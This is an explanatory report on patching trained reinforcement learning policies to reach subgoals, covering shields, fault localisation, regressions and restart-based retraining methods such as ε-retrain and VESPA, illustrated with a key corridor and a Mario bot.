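# Patching reinforcement learning policies to correct behaviour toward specified subgoals

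## What a policy patch is

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A policy patch changes what a trained agent does in a limited set of situations, usually so that it reaches some intermediate result there, and ideally leaves its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. For example, if a game-playing agent runs into the same enemy every time, a user can patch it by retraining it for a few seconds on that encounter while keeping the rest of its play.

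### The basic concepts

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and gives reward $r$, a single number. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

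A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it assigns one action to each state, $a = \pi(s)$. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, not just at the next step, and Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, express this total as the discounted return

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

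where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect when starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The Q function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect when taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. An agent with accurate Q values can improve its policy by comparing them and taking the action with the largest.

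The running example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, in which the agent can move left or right. The agent starts in cell 2. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). All other moves give a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. A wall stops the agent from moving left of cell 0, which contains a key that the agent picks up by entering the cell. The state consists of the agent's cell and whether it holds the key.

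The base policy, meaning the trained policy before anyone corrects it, always goes right. It reaches the exit in two moves and earns $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Its Q values are the same with and without the key, since the key affects neither movement nor reward:

| Cell | Q of going left | Q of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

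Going right is better in every row, so the base policy is optimal for the reward as written. However, the designer wants the agent to take the key before it leaves. Taking the key is a subgoal, an intermediate result the agent should reach on the way. Fetching it takes two moves left and four moves right, so the reward of 1 arrives on the sixth move and is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Further training on the same reward will not produce this behaviour, because it scores lower.

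Sutton and Barto generally advise against solving this kind of problem by also rewarding a subgoal, such as getting the key. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. They argue that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A patch does reward a subgoal, but only while the agent trains on the situation where its behaviour needs correcting.

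### Why a trained agent may need a local correction

In the corridor, the bad behaviour comes from a reward that omits something the designer cares about. Often, though, the reward includes every term the designer thought of but gives them the wrong weights. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, discusses drones that act as flying mobile-phone masts. Their reward adds up service quality and subtracts weighted penalties for energy use, collisions and broken constraints. The drones waste energy if service has too much weight, and the learned policy may break the constraints if the safety penalties have too little.

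The second cause is a wrong model of the environment. Some agents compute their policy from a learned estimate of the transition probabilities, and if that estimate is off, the policy can be bad even though the reward is right. The third cause is a state that never came up in training. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that learned control policies can behave unsafely in such states.

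All three causes appear in the system this report follows most closely. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) trained a bot on the first level of a *Super Mario Bros.* clone, then put it in a new level containing situations it had not met, where it failed in three places. To find out why, they tried the conventional remedy of adjusting the reward and trained eight new bots from scratch. Two fixed none of the three bugs. The other six fixed two bugs but still ran into enemies whenever there were coins overhead. They conclude that a wrong transition model caused the collisions with enemies and a badly specified reward caused the other two bugs. They inferred this by elimination and say they need a better way to establish causes.

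The same experiment gives the best available comparison of retraining and patching times. Each new bot took 3 to 7 hours to train, whereas a patch took about 5 to 30 seconds to compute on a laptop. The people who tested the system needed about 25 minutes on average to fix the three bugs, so the gap is smaller when human time is included, but still large. Retraining may not be an option, however. Zhou and colleagues assume that whoever repairs a policy no longer has its original training data, which seems realistic for a system already in use. Retraining also replaces the whole policy, so someone has to recheck all the behaviour that was fine before.

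Patching is not a general substitute for training. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that their method needs a reasonable base policy and is poorly suited to changing an agent's behaviour as a whole.

### The patching procedure

In the Mario system, a user pauses the game when the bot goes wrong and describes the situation by a few features, such as the distance to the nearest enemy and the contents of the squares around Mario. The user also picks an action the bot should have taken and a subgoal, such as killing the enemy. The system then builds a small training environment that fits the description. There the bot must take the suggested action for the first few steps, then mostly follows its old policy with some random moves. It is rewarded only for reaching the subgoal. Once the bot has succeeded three times, the system computes a new policy from what happened in the small environment and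 writes it into the old policy in every state that shares the described features.

Written out, a patch consists of a replacement policy $\pi_{\text{fix}}$ and a scope $C$, the set of states in which it replaces the base policy:

$$\pi'(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{fix}}(s) & \text{if } s \in C \\ \pi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the corridor, a patch that does what the designer wants has the scope "in cell 1 or cell 2, without the key" and the replacement action "left". The agent walks to cell 0 and takes the key. From then on it is outside the scope, so the base policy takes it to the exit. If the scope included only cell 2, the agent would step left into cell 1, and the base policy would send it straight back.

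In this report, "patch" always means a correction to the policy, whatever method produces it. Related work uses the word differently. Kim and Uther (2006), in *Patching Approximate Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, patch individual Q values where an approximation is poor. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes patches to a learned reward, which an ordinary algorithm then uses to train the policy.

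### How a patch differs from a shield

There is a way to stop a trained agent from doing something bad without touching its policy at all, which is to place a filter between the agent and its environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call such a filter a shield. They describe two positions for it. A preemptive shield hands the agent a list of safe actions before each decision. A post-posed shield waits for the agent's choice, lets it through if it is safe and substitutes another action if it is not. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write the second kind as

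$$\sigma(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \text{risk}(s,a) \le \delta \\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\text{risk}(s,a)$ is the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. The threshold $\delta$ is the highest risk the designer will accept, and $f$ picks the substitute action, such as braking or the safe action with the highest Q value.

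A shield has to look ahead. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Its inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet overflowing. To do this it needs a model of the tank, and the need for a model is the main practical obstacle to shielding. Pranger and Könighofer remark that shields have been studied thoroughly but used little, partly because few people in reinforcement learning have the expertise to build the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its shield needs only a list of the possible transitions and estimates their probabilities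 while the agent learns. The estimates are intervals, so someone still has to decide how to interpret them. If an action leads to disaster with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

The shield's formula resembles the patch's, but the shield tests the proposed action as well as the state, and it intervenes only when that action breaks the rule. It doesn't change the policy, so it works on a finished agent without further training but has to stay in place permanently. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even an agent trained behind a post-posed shield, with a penalty for each unsafe choice, may still have unsafe choices in its final policy. A merged patch is part of the policy and needs nothing running beside it, but it lacks the shield's guarantee, which holds as long as the model is correct.

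The more important difference for subgoals is that a shield forbids actions but does not by itself make the agent reach a subgoal. For example, under the rule "never enter cell 4 without the key", the only forbidden move is going right from cell 3 without the key. A post-posed shield changes only that move, and the only available substitute is going left. The shield sends the agent from cell 3 back to cell 2, the base policy sends it to cell 3 again, and this repeats forever. The agent never breaks the rule, but it also never gets the key and earns 0. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes this weakness more generally, saying that a shield that steps in only at the last moment can make the agent oscillate at the edge of the safe region or never finish its task. The shield in that paper looks several steps ahead and recomputes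 nearby Q values before it chooses a substitute.

Training with the shield already in place also helps. In the corridor, an agent that can leave only with the key will learn, if it explores enough, to take the route worth 0.59, because it can earn nothing without fetching the key. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents trained behind a shield did better than agents given one only after training, and suggests that this is because a policy learned without the shield may contradict it. But this approach requires retraining, which a patch is supposed to avoid.

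The two approaches can also work together. Zhou and colleagues pair a learned policy with a shield, a safety controller that takes over when it predicts trouble. Frequent switching degrades performance, and the controller's checks take computing time at every step. So they patch the policy, using the controller's interventions as training examples, until it rarely needs the controller, while keeping it as close as possible to the original.

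### Two kinds of side effect

A patch can do harm in two ways, which different tests reveal. The first is a regression, where the agent behaves worse after the patch in states or tasks that the patch was not meant to change. Suppose the designer of the corridor patch describes the scope as "in cell 1 or cell 2" and forgets to add "without the key". The agent walks left and takes the key. The base policy then moves it right into cell 1, the patch sends it back to cell 0, and it keeps moving between the two cells. The agent has reached the subgoal, but its return has fallen from 0.9 to 0.

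A patch can cause regressions even when its description is careful. *AeroRSI* (2026), which concerns drones that follow instructions in ordinary language, describes a policy that drifts when it trains only on repairs. Repairs contain many turns, so the drone begins to turn more often in parts of the flight where nothing needed repairing. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) defines the repair problem to rule out such losses. The repaired controller must still succeed from every starting state where the original did, and within that limit the repair fixes as many of the other states as possible. This is stricter than requiring a better average, since a controller can improve on average and still fail in cases it used to handle.

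The second kind is an environmental side effect, which is damage the agent does to things its reward does not account for. Suppose there is a vase in cell 1 of the corridor. The base policy never enters that cell from the start position, so the vase is safe. The patched agent passes through cell 1 on its way to the key and back, and its reward gives it no reason to avoid the vase. The patch would still pass a test that checks only whether the agent takes the key and reaches the exit.

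Training on the subgoal alone adds to this danger because it removes any penalties in the original reward. If someone patched one of Bista's drones to recharge earlier and rewarded it only for reaching the charging station, it would not be penalised for collisions while learning the new route.

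## Finding the decision that needs correcting

To patch a policy, a user must first find the decision to change. They start from a run in which the agent behaved badly and end with a specification of the patch. In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's Mario system, the specification is $\langle F_{\text{fix}}, g_{\text{fix}}, a_{\text{fix}} \rangle$, the features, subgoal and action that the user chooses.

A person often has to pick out the bad run because it can earn a high reward. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that earns a higher reward by ignoring stop signs and arriving sooner. The corridor agent that leaves without the key also earns a high reward, 0.9, which is the most it can earn.

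### Why the visible failure comes late

Suppose the corridor episode ends after six moves, and the agent fails if it has not left with the key by then. An agent in cell $c$ without the key needs $c$ moves to reach the key and four more to reach the exit, so it needs at least $c + 4$ moves left to succeed. It starts with exactly the six moves it needs, but after one move to the right it has five left and needs seven. That move makes failure certain, although the failure only becomes visible on the second move, when the agent leaves without the key. A user who paused the run in cell 3 and told the agent to turn round would be one move too late. For the same reason, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) traces failures back to earlier states before retraining a policy.

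Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the delay in coding agents, which are language models that work through a software problem step by step. They took 47 failed runs and restarted the agent from many points in each, about 331 times per run, to estimate its chance of success at each point. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The run could no longer be saved a median of six steps after that drop. They also asked four AI models to read the transcripts and name the first mistake. At about two thirds of the steps the models chose, the agent's chance of success had not fallen.

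In 30 of the 47 runs, however, the failure had no single cause, and the chance of success fell over many steps. The method is also of limited use for patching because it measures what this particular agent would go on to do, errors included. A bot that runs into the same enemy every time has no chance of success from the start of the level, so there is no drop to find. Locating its mistake requires considering what a better policy could still have done.

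### The definition of a fault

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) ask this question in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. They call a state a bug if the policy may fail from there but another policy would certainly not. If a car accelerates into a wall, the earlier states in that run are bugs too, including the one 27 steps back where it turned a corner, even though the turn may have been a good decision. They therefore define a fault as a specific decision. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues use this definition in the following form in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*.

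A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there with certainty, whatever the environment does. All other states are unsafe. A car that is moving too fast to brake is in an unsafe state even though it has not crashed yet. The pair $(s, \pi(s))$ is a fault if

1. $s$ lies on a run of the policy $\pi$,
2. $s$ is safe, and
3. at least one state that can follow when the agent takes $\pi(s)$ is unsafe.

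To decide whether a state is safe, one can compute a value that is 0 for safe states and 1 for unsafe ones. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, write it as

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure} \\ \min_a \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that can follow $s$ under action $a$. The maximum assumes the worst possible outcome of each action, and the minimum lets the agent choose the best action. The calculation starts with 0 for every state that is not a failure and repeats until nothing changes. In the corridor with a six-move limit, the fault is going right from cell 2 on the first move. Without the limit, it is going right from cell 3 without the key.

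If every action has only one possible outcome, a failed run that starts in a safe state contains exactly one fault. The agent must cross from safe to unsafe at some point, and it cannot cross back, because any state from which it could return to safety would itself be safe. When chance plays a part, a lucky outcome can return the agent to safety, so one run can contain several faults. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses the idea of a well-defined point of failure to train web-browsing agents. A stronger model finds the first mistake in a failed run and rewrites the run from there.

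*Who Broke the System?* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating language models, uses a stricter criterion. It defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which correcting a single action would reverse the failure. The corridor has no such step, because if the agent goes left once, the base policy turns it round again. Jain and colleagues tested how often one change per run is enough and found that it was not enough for a considerable share of their bug states. This is one reason a patch needs a scope as well as a corrected action.

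The definition has two gaps that matter for patching. First, it can miss bugs that don't lead to failure. In one of the three Mario bugs, the bot jumps in circles forever in front of an enemy trapped between a pipe and a platform. It never dies, so it never commits a fault unless running out of time also counts as a failure. Second, avoiding every fault may keep an agent from reaching its goal. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of crossing a road at the risk of being hit by a meteorite. Strictly, stepping off the pavement is a fault, but the agent can't cross without doing so. They suggest allowing a small probability of failure and calling a decision a fault if it makes that limit impossible to keep, but they leave the method for finding such faults to future work.

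### Locating faults by testing

Jain and colleagues locate faults in two stages, starting with a search for failed runs by random testing, or fuzzing. They start the policy from a random initial state and let it choose its own actions, but where chance decides what happens next, they steer towards the outcomes that look closest to failure. If several look equally close, they search further ahead. This found many more failures than sampling the outcomes evenly, but no version of the search found any failures in a block-stacking task.

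They then work backwards from the end of each failed run and check whether each state is safe by searching for an alternative policy that avoids failure from there. This order lets them reuse the results for later states when they check earlier ones. The best search found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. Schmalz and Jain proved that this search's running time can grow exponentially on some problems. Their replacement avoids the exponential growth by starting from the policy under test and changing it only where it reaches unsafe states.

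Cascioli and colleagues repair policies made of decision tree ensembles. Fixing one fault may expose another, so they repeat the testing and analysis after each repair. They also run a formal safety check, though testing alone led to an equally safe policy in all but one of the benchmarks they report.

The backward search needs a model of every possible transition, which is rarely available for a game or a driving simulator. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a less demanding check, counting a failure against an agent only if a separately trained policy succeeds from the same start. They also found that plain random testing competes well with specialised methods on simple tasks, while guided search becomes more important in a complex driving simulator. The second policy's success shows only that the failure was avoidable at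 the start, not which decision made it unavoidable.

### How the Mario system explains a decision

In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's system, the user searches for the decision by pausing the game and scrolling back along a timeline. Most participants in their user study stressed the importance of finding the exact frame where the bot starts to go wrong. The system then generates an explanation with four elements for the chosen frame.

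**Relevant features.** The system collects states whose value is within about 5% of the current state's value, keeps those where the policy takes the same action, and shows their two most common features. In the corridor, cell 2 has a value of 0.9 and no other cell is within 5% of that, so the group contains only cell 2 with the key and cell 2 without it. "Cell 2" occurs twice, while "key held" and "key not held" occur once each, so the explanation doesn't show that the key matters. Zolfagharian and colleagues group states more strictly, by the Q values of all actions, but the base policy's Q values are also the same with and without the key. Both methods group states by what the agent has learned to tell apart, so they cannot identify a distinction it never learned.

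The system describes danger by translating the learned probabilities of moving into a state with negative reward into words. It calls anything above 90% "certain" and anything up to 10% "impossible", although an event with a probability of 8% has a 57% chance of happening at least once in ten encounters. It calls a situation "dangerous" only if a bad state is more likely than not. The probabilities also cover only a single step. When the bot runs into enemies under coins, the system explains that running right is certain to be safe. The enemy is still far away in that frame, so the explanation may be true of the next step but useless as a warning.

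**Current subgoal.** The system simulates the next two seconds, adds up each reward term separately, and presents the term with the largest total as the subgoal. For the same bug, this is making progress to the right. A reward that the bot would only collect after those two seconds cannot show up as its subgoal.

For a "why" question, the system compares the bot's action with the second-best one according to the same simulation. For a "why didn't" question, the user names the alternative, and the system also searches for a feature value that would have made the bot choose it. When a user asks why the bot didn't jump right, the explanation is that jumping right would make less progress, but that the bot would do it if one of the squares around it contained a pipe. This suggests that the bot jumps for obstacles and not for this enemy. In the corridor, the search for a feature value that would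 make the policy go left from cell 2 would find nothing, because the base policy goes right in every state. The designer would learn from this that the policy ignores the key.

The user then edits this explanation into the specification of a patch.

There is some evidence that comparisons of this kind help people find causes. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to generate a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose the desired action. In a randomised study with 70 people, those who saw the pictures were significantly better at identifying why an agent had failed. However, the researchers had caused every failure by moving, blocking or removing an object, so the pictures were well suited to revealing the cause. It's less clear that they would help when the reward is at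 fault.

### Wrong reward or wrong transition model

More training on a wrong reward will not help, but a wrong transition model may improve with more experience. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi blame the transition model for the collisions under coins, because all eight bots they retrained with changed rewards still collided. They blame the reward for the other two bugs, jumping in circles and dying when an overhead platform cut a jump short, because six of the eight bots no longer had them.

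The evidence for this is weak. Each new bot also learned its transition model from scratch, so the two bugs may have disappeared because the model improved. Retraining a bot with the original reward would have tested this, but no such control is reported. None of the eight rewards removed the remaining bug, but a different reward might have. Without a description of the changes to the reward, it is hard to judge how wide a range they covered.

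The success of the patches doesn't show whether the bug came from too little experience of the transitions or from the reward, because a patch gathers new experience and replaces the reward at the same time. It does make it unlikely that the bot's features are too coarse to express the right behaviour, because users fixed the bug under the coins with the same features.

A cleaner test would keep the learned transition model fixed, change only the reward and recompute the policy. Another would compare the learned probabilities with how often the events happen in the game. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) checks physics simulators directly. In a simulated robot arm, its method identified the faulty constant, a ratio of 1.3 between the lengths of the arm's two segments instead of the specified 1.1. The Mario bot's model has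 learned probabilities instead of such constants, so comparing those with observed frequencies is the nearest equivalent.

### A specification for the key corridor

In the corridor, the transitions are correct and the known cause is that the reward omits the key. The subgoal is to take the key, and the suggested action is "left". The features are harder to choose. The table shows what the agent does from cell 2, without a move limit, if a patch replaces "right" with "left" wherever the named features hold.

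| Features in the specification | Behaviour from cell 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Key not held | Takes the key, then leaves | 0.59 |
| Cell 1 or 2, key not held | Takes the key, then leaves | 0.59 |
| Cell 2, key not held | Moves between cells 2 and 1 forever | 0 |
| Cell 3, key not held | Moves between cells 2 and 3 forever | 0 |
| Cell 1 or 2 | Takes the key, then moves between cells 0 and 1 forever | 0 |

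The row for cell 3 corrects only the fault, so the agent ends up in the same loop as with the shield. Cascioli and colleagues saw something similar in one of their block-stacking tasks. Their repairs removed all the failures they could measure, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 37% because the repaired policy kept cycling.

The last row omits "key not held", which causes the regression described earlier. This error is harder to notice, because the agent takes the key every time during training and the patch appears to work.

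The designer can correct that specification by adding the missing feature, but only if the agent's state includes it. If the state recorded the cell but not the key, cell 1 would look the same on the way to the key and on the way back. A policy that assigns one action to each state would have to move in the same direction both times, so no patch of this kind could make it fetch the key and leave. Similarly, some of the Mario users could not make every change they wanted because the bot's features could not express them.

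## Training in a restricted environment

Once a situation has been specified, the agent needs to practise in it. In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's system, the bot practises only in the small level that fits the user's description, and it stops if it fails there too often. The system estimates the transition probabilities for the replacement policy from these attempts alone.

### Why ordinary training rarely reaches the problem

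Suppose the corridor agent follows its base policy but makes a random move one time in ten. Starting from cell 2, it reaches the key before the exit in about 0.28% of episodes. Starting from cell 1, it does so in 5.3%, so moving the start by one cell makes this useful experience about 19 times as common.

Rare failures are hard to practise because ordinary training seldom encounters them. König and colleagues examined a decision tree that balances a pole on a moving cart and scores close to the maximum return. It failed from only 12 of the 100 million start states they sampled, so ordinary training would encounter such a failure about once every 8 million episodes.

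An agent can get little practice in a situation where it often fails if that situation comes late in an episode. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, trained agents for a card game in which a winning run takes several hundred decisions. In one early measurement, the boss fight at the end of the third act accounted for 59% of an agent's losses but only 7% of its decisions.

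*BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a simulated humanoid robot was failing for lack of practice. The robot had to learn 40 motion clips and kept failing at one spot, where it rolls on the floor and then stands up. About 1% of training episodes started in the ten seconds before that spot. Repairing the reference motion didn't help, but starting 10% of episodes in those ten seconds did. The robot then failed in none of 256 test runs, whereas a robot trained the same way without the change still failed in up to 19% of runs at the later checkpoints. This was a single training run, but the robot also learned the clip when it trained on nothing else, so the motion was within its ability.

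### Mixing ordinary starts with problem regions

The start-state distribution gives the probability that a training episode begins in each state. Most methods for concentrating practice replace the ordinary distribution $D_0$ with a mixture

$$D_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,D_0 + p\,D_{\text{fix}},$$

where $D_{\text{fix}}$ covers only the problem regions and $p$ is the share of episodes that start there. The $D_{\text{fix}}$ part makes sure that the agent meets the problem often enough to learn from it. The $D_0$ part keeps the agent practising everything else, which protects it from regressions.

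The Mario system in effect uses $p = 1$ while it computes a patch. It can do this because it writes the result into the policy only within the scope. But in a neural network, changing the weights for one state can alter behaviour in others. *BeyondMimic* (2025), which also trains humanoid robots, therefore starts more episodes where the robot often fails but spreads a fixed share evenly over the whole motion. *X-WBC* (2026) sets this share at 10%.

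Weighting starts by failure rate doesn't work for every patch. The corridor agent that leaves without the key has not failed by its own reward, so a sampler that looks for failures would never send it back. *RedirectMimic* (2026) deals with this problem when changing part of a robot's motion, where the old movement is still physically possible but now has the wrong content. It starts a share $\rho$ of the episodes in or just before the edited passages, with

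$$\rho = \min(\rho_{\max},\ \kappa\, p_{\text{pool}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{pool}}$ is the fraction of the motion library that these starting points make up. The factor $\kappa$ gives a short edit more practice than it would get in proportion to its length, and the cap $\rho_{\max}$ keeps a long edit from leaving too little practice for the rest of the library. With $\kappa = 10$, for example, an edit that covers 1% of the library would get 10% of the starts.

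When an agent has several problem regions, practising most where it loses most is not always the best way to divide its practice. Chen and Xie give a simple example of a game with two stages, which the agent passes with probability 0.6 and 0.5. It loses 40% of its runs in the first stage and 30% in the second, but raising the first stage's pass rate by one percentage point adds only 0.5 points to the overall win rate, compared with 0.6 for the second.

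They therefore tested the rule in 18 training runs, one for each combination of two game characters, three random initialisations and three training methods. For one character, agents that restarted in proportion to their losses won 10.55% of games. Agents that restarted evenly across all situations and agents that never restarted both won 6.97%. For the other character, agents won between 5.2% and 5.6% under all three methods, with no clear difference. Restarting alone brought no benefit on average, and choosing the restarts by losses helped one of the two characters.

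More concentrated practice can even make a policy worse. At the highest difficulty the game ends with two boss fights in a row, so Chen and Xie started extra episodes at the second fight, repeated each fight four times and added a reward for its outcome. One character then won 102 of 1,024 games, compared with 138 after the same amount of training without this programme. The other character's result hardly changed. Because the programme changed both the reward and the starting points, it's unclear which change caused the drop in wins.

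### ε-retrain

In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) collect the problem regions automatically. They apply the method to an agent learning from scratch, but it could also be used to patch a finished policy.

The environment has to signal every time the agent breaks a rule, for example by colliding with something. The method then takes the state one step before the violation and widens each of its features into an interval of width $\omega$. With $\omega = 0.05$, a distance reading might become the interval from 0.03 to 0.08. The intervals form a box around the state, and the method stores this box, called a bubble, as a "retrain area". This assumes that states similar to one that led to a collision are also likely to lead to one. Marzari and colleagues don't rely on this assumption in a power grid, where a small change in the state can have large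 effects, so they set $\omega$ to zero and store the exact state.

Without further steps, a hundred collisions with the same wall would produce a hundred nearly identical boxes. The method therefore compares each new box with the stored ones. For a single feature, the distance between two intervals is the larger of the gap between their lower ends and the gap between their upper ends:

$$d\big([l,u],[l',u']\big) = \max\big(|l-l'|,\ |u-u'|\big).$$

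If this distance is at most $\beta$ for every feature, the method merges the boxes by taking the smaller lower end and the larger upper end. With $\beta = 0.03$, the intervals $[0.03, 0.08]$ and $[0.05, 0.10]$ have a distance of 0.02 and merge into $[0.03, 0.10]$. The method picks among the stored boxes with equal probability, so merging also stops a frequent kind of violation from taking up most of the practice.

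Each new episode starts in a retrain area with probability $\varepsilon$, if one exists, and from an ordinary start otherwise. $\varepsilon$ corresponds to $p$ in the mixture, but it falls linearly from 1 to a minimum during training. In the theoretical argument the minimum is zero, so the agent ends up training only on ordinary starts. In the experiments, the best setting was a minimum of 0.5, reached three quarters of the way through training, so half of the episodes could still start in retrain areas at the end.

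#### The improvement bound

Marzari and colleagues also prove a bound, which extends an earlier result for the training algorithm TRPO. Algorithms of this type estimate the return of a new policy $\pi'$ from the states that the old policy $\pi$ visited. The estimate is somewhat off because the new policy will visit different states. The bound limits the error when episodes start from the mixture:

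$$\left|\bar\psi(\pi') - \bar L_\pi(\pi')\right| \;\le\; \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,k + \varepsilon\,k'\big].$$

On the left, $\bar\psi(\pi')$ is the new policy's true expected return and $\bar L_\pi(\pi')$ is the estimate. On the right, $\alpha$ limits how often the two policies choose different actions in any state. An action's advantage is its Q value minus the value of the state, and $k$ and $k'$ are the largest advantages the agent can encounter from ordinary starts and from retrain areas, respectively. If $k'$ is no larger than $k$, the error limit is no worse than without retraining. The older guarantee then still applies, so the true return improves if the estimated gain exceeds a penalty that grows with the size of the policy change.

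The condition $k' \le k$ holds when the ordinary starts cover the whole state space, because they then include the retrain areas. Marzari and colleagues assume such uniform starts, which a game that always begins at the same point doesn't have. They also acknowledge that the theory behind the bound doesn't hold for most practical algorithms that use neural networks.

A more serious gap for patching is that the guarantee concerns only the return averaged over the mixture, so a policy can satisfy it while getting worse at its original task. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for example, a policy counts as improved if its return rises by 0.2 from starts in the retrain areas and falls by 0.1 from ordinary starts.

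#### Results

The experiments covered two simulated running robots with speed limits, a power grid and a robot that navigates around obstacles, with 50 training runs per method. ε-retrain helped most clearly when Marzari and colleagues added it to algorithms that already penalise violations and adjust the penalty during training. With one of these algorithms, it cut the share of training steps in which the hopping robot broke its speed limit from 57% to 4%. For the second running robot, the share fell from 33% to zero. In the power grid, the share of steps with violations rose from 44% to 59%, because restarting in an unstable grid exposes the agent to more instability.

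These figures describe behaviour during training. By the end, both running robots kept within their limits with or without ε-retrain, and they earned more reward without it. In the navigation task, the researchers used a verification program to measure how much of three retrain areas would still lead to a collision. This share was smaller for agents trained with ε-retrain in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, the three areas came from the ε-retrain agents' training, so the test favoured those agents.

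### VESPA

VESPA, a method by König and colleagues, starts from a finished policy, so it is closer to a patch. The policy is a decision tree, which divides the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each.

A verifier first checks whether the policy is safe for 200 steps from every possible start state. It treats the start states as a single region and splits this region wherever the tree's action changes. It then uses the environment's equations to compute where each piece can be one step later, and repeats the procedure. A region that leaves the safe part of the state space is a counterexample. Because the verifier rounds every region outwards, the regions contain every state the agent can reach, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm.

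In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the pole has already fallen in the counterexample, so starting the agent there would be useless. The verifier therefore records the actions that led to each region and runs the environment's equations backwards along them. It goes back ten steps in CartPole, a number König and colleagues chose by trying 2, 6, 10 and 14 on separate policies. With a fixed number of steps, the agent can still start after the fault, where no policy can avoid failure. This risk is greater with ε-retrain, which goes back only one step. A backward search like that of Jain and colleagues could check whether a state still allows recovery, but it would take more computation.

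Half of the new training episodes then start in the regions found this way, with each region equally likely regardless of size, and half start normally. After 100,000 steps of training, the verifier checks the new policy. In CartPole, the new policy replaces the old one if its proof covers at least as many steps. In the other task, MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley within 200 steps. There the new policy replaces the old one if it is fully proven or succeeds from a larger share of the start positions.

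The control group went through the same loop, with the same verifier and rule for accepting policies, but all its episodes started normally. Any difference between the two groups must therefore come from the start states or chance.

| | Before | Half of starts from counterexamples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, runs with a fully proven policy | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar, mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |
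| CartPole, mean number of steps proven safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole, mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |

In MountainCar, most of the benefit came from continued training with a verifier that rejects bad candidates, since the control did this too and succeeded in 46 runs. The counterexamples led to seven more successes. They also shortened training somewhat. In the 42 pairs where both methods found a proof, VESPA averaged 2.2 rounds and the control 2.7.

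In CartPole, VESPA reached about 85 proven steps in two rounds, while the control took ten. No run reached the full 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory first in 40 of 48 VESPA runs and 26 of 48 control runs, so the final figures are lower bounds and the true difference between the methods is uncertain.

König and colleagues suspect that CartPole's return regressed because training episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the control's episodes also ended at step 200 and its return fell only to 477. The rest of the fall comes from the start states, perhaps because VESPA's counterexample episodes began in the middle of a run and were therefore even shorter. The median return after VESPA was 492, so a minority of badly damaged policies pulled the mean down. The loop accepted these policies because its test for CartPole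 checked only the proven steps, not the return.

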